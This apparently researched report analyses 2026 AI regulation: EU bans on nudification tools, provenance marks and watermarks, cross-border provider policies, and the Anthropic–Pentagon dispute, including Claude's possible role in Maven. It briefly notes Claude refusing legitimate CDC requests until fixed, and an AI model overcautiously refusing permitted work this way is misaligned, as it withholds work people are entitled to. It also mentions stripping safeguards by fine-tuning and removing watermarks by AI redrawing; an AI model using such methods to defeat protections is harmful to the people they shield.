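AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, supported a ban while lawmakers were negotiating. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the ban could reach too far, especially for open-source AI, and argued that it should apply only to systems without adequate safeguards or corrective action. The final law has a similar condition for general tools. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system.

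Open models are still a difficult case, because a publisher can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Further training that takes few resources can also remove a model's safeguards, and it is unclear whether this counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the publisher may not be responsible for what the altered model produces. If regulators consider the change minor because it takes so few resources, few open image models could comply.

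In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, agrees that the harms are real but says lawmakers rushed the bans and should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing Article 5. That procedure might have produced clearer definitions, though it would probably have taken longer.

#### Who enforces it, and from when

The EU's AI Office supervises providers that build both the model and the product, as well as AI systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others, such as a small company that builds a nudification app on someone else's model. Since many people find these apps through app stores or search engines, the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to limit the apps' spread, EUbusiness reported.

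The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the duties start on different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on output from newly released generative AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generative systems released before 2 August |
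| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### Three ways to handle conflicting laws

A provider can apply the strictest rule worldwide. For example, Anthropic's child safety rules use a single age limit of 18, which matches the limit in the EU directive on child sexual abuse. This approach is fairly easy to adopt because a company can follow the strictest rule without breaking laxer laws. It fails if one country requires something that another forbids, such as when one requires a company to keep certain user data and another requires the company to delete it.

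Another option is to offer different features by country. X, for example, limited one of its blocks on Grok's bikini images to places where such images were illegal. This lets a company keep a feature where the law permits it, but the images can still reach the victim's country. If that country is in the EU, a regulator might argue that people are using the output there. A milder option is to vary only the terms by country. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) applies to people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, while everyone else gets a different version.

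A company can also decline to offer its service in some places. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and some other regions, and it forbids access that violates its Supported Regions Policy. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A Berlin design firm majority-owned by a company headquartered in China therefore can't use Claude, even though it follows the same German laws as German-owned firms that can.

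Anthropic explained the ownership rule mainly on national security grounds, arguing that companies controlled by such countries could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule therefore has a broader purpose than avoiding a conflict between laws. It also excludes companies that have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic may have trouble finding a customer's true owner if the customer uses several holding companies.

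### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling laws make all three choices harder because they regulate the file itself, which may pass through several countries after the provider delivers it. These laws rely on provenance marks, and each kind of mark can fail in a different way.

#### Metadata and watermarks

Content Credentials record a file's origin and edits in metadata stored alongside the picture or sound. The tool that makes an image signs this record cryptographically and ties it to the image with a hash, so a checker can detect changes to either one. The record can be detailed, but a screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove metadata from uploads.

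To add an invisible watermark to an image, the provider makes tiny pixel changes in a pattern spread across the picture, so that a detector can still find it after some cropping or compression. The watermark usually carries less information than metadata, and an attacker may be able to remove it by having another AI model redraw the picture.

| What happens to an image | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
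|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the original file | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| A website removes metadata | Lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Someone crops the edges | Lost or invalid unless the editor updates it | Usually survives | Lost if it was at the edge |
| Another AI model redraws the picture | Lost | Often lost | Often lost |

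Text has no pixels, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a method in which software uses each word (strictly, each token) to divide the possible next words into two groups, then makes the model favour one group. If the groups are the same size, text without the watermark should use words from the favoured group about half the time.

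If 130 of the 200 words in a text come from the favoured group, the text probably has the watermark, because chance would produce a result at least that high in fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts. A 20-word message with 13 favoured words has the same share, but chance would produce at least that many about 13 percent of the time. A detector therefore provides little evidence about short messages. Translating or thoroughly rewriting a long text can also remove the pattern.

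No method can show that an unmarked picture is real. It may come from an open model that adds no mark, or someone may have removed the mark. A mark can also cast doubt on a genuine picture. If someone uses an AI tool to brighten a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, the politician might point to the mark as evidence that the whole picture is fake.

#### Duties in the EU, China and India

The EU requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). China and India rely more on labels that people can see or hear.

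| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable mark on all four kinds of content | Metadata that identifies the provider; watermarks encouraged | Permanent metadata or a similar mark, where technically feasible |
| Visible or audible label | Required from organisations that publish deepfakes and some texts on public matters | Required from providers if the content could confuse the public | Required from tools that make realistic images, audio or video |
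| Duties for social platforms | No general duty in the AI Act to check uploads | Look for marks and label suspected AI content | Large platforms must ask uploaders and check their answers |

Suppose a bakery generates a realistic picture of an invented customer. In the EU, the image tool's provider has to add a hidden mark, but the bakery probably doesn't need a visible label, because the AI Act defines a deepfake as resembling an existing person, object, place or event. Under India's rules, the picture probably needs a visible label because viewers could mistake the customer for a real person. In China, the provider would normally add a label, but the bakery could ask for a copy without it. The provider would then have to explain the bakery's labelling duties and keep a record for at least six months.

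Hidden marks are a good candidate for a single worldwide rule because they barely affect users. A visible label can help a voter judge a political video but would spoil a birthday card, so visible labels are a poor candidate. The most practical approach is probably to add hidden marks everywhere and visible labels where the law requires them. This still won't satisfy every country. If someone makes an unlabelled picture in France and posts it in India, India also needs platforms to find the hidden mark and add a label.

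The EU's approach also depends on compatible detectors. If only a company's own detector can read its mark, a newspaper has to run every suspicious picture through many tools. The 2026 amendments let the Commission encourage industry codes on marking and detection, and impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

### Should one rule apply to everyone?

A company's worldwide rule can protect people whose governments don't. Article 5 restricts what companies offer and use in the EU, but EDRi complains that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. A factory in a country with no such law could therefore buy European software that monitors its workers' emotions. Anthropic's policy would forbid the factory from using Claude for this unless the purpose was medical or related to safety, but it would protect the workers only if Anthropic found out what the factory was doing.

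Companies also apply strict laws in every market because a single version of a product is often cheaper to run. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the law comes from the EU. The main objection is that people elsewhere never voted for the officials who wrote the rule. This objection is easy to overlook when the rule bans fake nudes, but companies could spread a strict law against blasphemy or criticism of a government in the same way.

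A company's own rules can also block a use of AI that a democratic country has chosen to allow. Article 5 lets EU countries authorise live face recognition to search for an abducted child, under strict conditions and normally with a judge's prior approval. OpenAI's rules forbid police from using its services for this unless the company grants an exception, and Anthropic's standard policy has no exception for such a search. The companies may have good reasons, since police could use the same system to track protesters. But a parliament has already weighed that danger, and its members can be replaced by voters, who have no vote on a company's usage policy.

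A company's refusal is less drastic than a law because the police can look for another supplier. This argument is fairly convincing for face recognition, which many specialised companies sell, but would be much weaker if only two or three companies offered a capability and all had the same rule.

The case for a worldwide rule is strongest when the harm can easily cross borders and falls on someone who never agreed to it. Fake intimate images meet both conditions, and a woman in a country with weak laws has as much reason to object to them as a woman in the EU. The case is weaker for rules on political campaigning or the exact size of a label, because democracies reasonably differ on these and a local rule affects mostly local people. A provider that applies a strict rule everywhere could at least publish its reasons and let users in each country challenge them in their own language.

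## Government customers: exceptions and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can try to negotiate different terms from those in a company's usage policy. It often needs to, because rules written for the public forbid much of the ordinary work of an army or intelligence service. Anthropic's general policy, for example, bans targeting software and battlefield management. It also bans tracking people without their consent, which intelligence agencies often need to do.

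### How the exceptions work

Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its restrictions to their "public mission and legal authorities". It must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harm. The clause doesn't specify which bans a contract can relax, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

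OpenAI's approval requirement for national security and law enforcement also covers intelligence work. Agencies that already had an agreement when the rule took effect in November 2026 keep any permissions the agreement expressly grants, according to OpenAI's summary of the changes.

In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or official oversight. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets.

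Under these principles, people can set a weapon's type of target, area and time limit, then let it act within those limits without approving every action. Suppose a commander allows a system to attack any missile boat in a certain bay for two hours. OpenAI would examine such a use closely but might approve it.

The definition of mass domestic surveillance is also limited to "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. It might not cover a programme that analysed every resident's phone records if a legislature had authorised the programme and set some limits. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to clarify the principles over time, as in a common law system. However, it promises only to share these precedents within the company, whereas courts usually publish their judgments.

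### What each side asked for

Most of the public facts about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the events that neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for using Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision.

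In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Better models could eventually remove the reliability concern but would make the surveillance concern worse.

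On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

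Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban on contractors would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for this ban.

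### Two designations and two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it was challenging each designation in a different court.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military purchases of sensitive technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
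| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic on 27 August | For the government, by 2 to 1, on 25 September |

#### The ruling for Anthropic

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

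By August the government's lawyers were arguing mainly that the government could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms is not the sort of covert sabotage that the 2010 law covers.

The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. This was reasonable, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and the penalties came only after Anthropic rejected the new terms. But the restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael also emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile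 with a suspicion of sabotage.

The government's account of the designation's scope raises similar doubts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt Claude, it should also have worried about code that Claude wrote.

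#### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

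This is a serious concern because no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Good test results may not reassure a customer that doesn't trust the company that trained the model. However, the same is true of every company's models, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. The different results may be partly due to the wording of the two laws, since the 2010 law requires a risk from an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person.

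On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted from three earlier cases that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

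At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had one win and one loss. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's order blocks the wider measures, including the ban on unrelated business with contractors, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

### Who should decide

Voters can hold elected officials, but not an AI company's executives, accountable for how the military fights. Someone also has to interpret any limit, and in combat there may be no time to ask the supplier whether a defence system counts as autonomous. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the condition would be unacceptable for a ship's crew under missile attack. A military that buys from five companies could also face five definitions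 of surveillance. OpenAI partly agrees with this argument, since its principles leave difficult choices about force and privacy to democratic governments acting within the law.

A company can refuse to support a use its product wasn't designed for, as an engineer can refuse to certify a car bridge for tanks, and the government can hire someone else. Police can likewise use another supplier when a company's rules forbid live face recognition. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In one meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many suppliers to choose from but also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", so it is unclear how replaceable he thought Claude was.

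Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic's limits prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice, though the Pentagon would have conceded that a supplier may set them.

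The limits matter most for uses that no law forbids. For example, an agency might buy location records from data brokers and ask a model to work out where every resident of a city worships. If this is legal, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it, but a contract that bans mass surveillance does not. Such a contract is still a poor substitute for a law, because the public may never see it, it binds only one supplier, and the company can give up the limit in exchange for a larger sale. But Congress may take years to act, and a contract can provide some protection in the meantime.

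*Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contract, lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The prohibition in the contract language OpenAI published is narrower. That language allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this restriction might weaken too, unless another term prevented that.

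### Limits that the provider cannot check

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the scoring system can't block anything. Anthropic's lack of access to the model helped it in court, because it meant the company couldn't sabotage the model in the middle of an operation. It also means Anthropic can't tell whether the Pentagon is keeping its promises.

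A model trained to refuse prohibited requests can do so even when the provider can't see them. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But a request may not show whether the use is prohibited. A list of phone numbers may not reveal whether their owners are American, and a request to rank targets doesn't show whether an officer will check the ranking. Anthropic would also have to tell the Pentagon about such refusals, since hidden ones would justify Michael's fears.

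A provider may also hear about violations from contractors, its own staff or journalists, but it will probably ask fewer questions about them if it expects the customer to see the questions as hostile. For example, an Anthropic executive once questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael's memo still cited the questioning as a sign of hostility.

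OpenAI said its approach protects its red lines better than relying mainly on a usage policy. It runs its models in the cloud, controls its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances. This should let it update a classifier after finding a new kind of misuse, an advantage over handing over a finished model. In an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won a Pentagon deal. The safety layer's value depends on how much the cleared staff can see and whether they can stop a use they consider prohibited.

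OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. For high-risk uses, it calls for government oversight officials with enough access and expertise to check how the agency uses the technology, with help from audit logs or misuse classifiers where needed. This seems more realistic than expecting a company to monitor an army's use of its product. An inspector with the right clearance could, for instance, search the logs for mass queries about Americans. This would work only if the inspector were independent of the people running the programme and the agency kept complete logs.

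### Claude and the Maven system

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon could still use Claude at that point, under the phase-out. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and had said that humans made the final decisions.

One of these tools was Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was said to be running Claude at the time.

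Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Claude may therefore have helped select the school, done unrelated work within Maven, or had nothing to do with the strike.

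Even if Claude did help, the Pentagon may not have broken Anthropic's terms. If Claude analysed intelligence and officers chose the targets, this was probably not lethal autonomous warfare. But officers can make such decisions carefully or almost automatically. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams may have worked at once and may have checked some targets long before the war. Even a thorough review can lead to a terrible mistake if the intelligence is out of date.

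OpenAI's principles require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", which is the right standard for such a system. An investigator applying it to Minab would need to know what Maven showed the officers, which parts came from Claude, how long the officers spent on the target and whether anyone had warned them about the school. Some of the answers might be in the prompts, which Anthropic cannot access.
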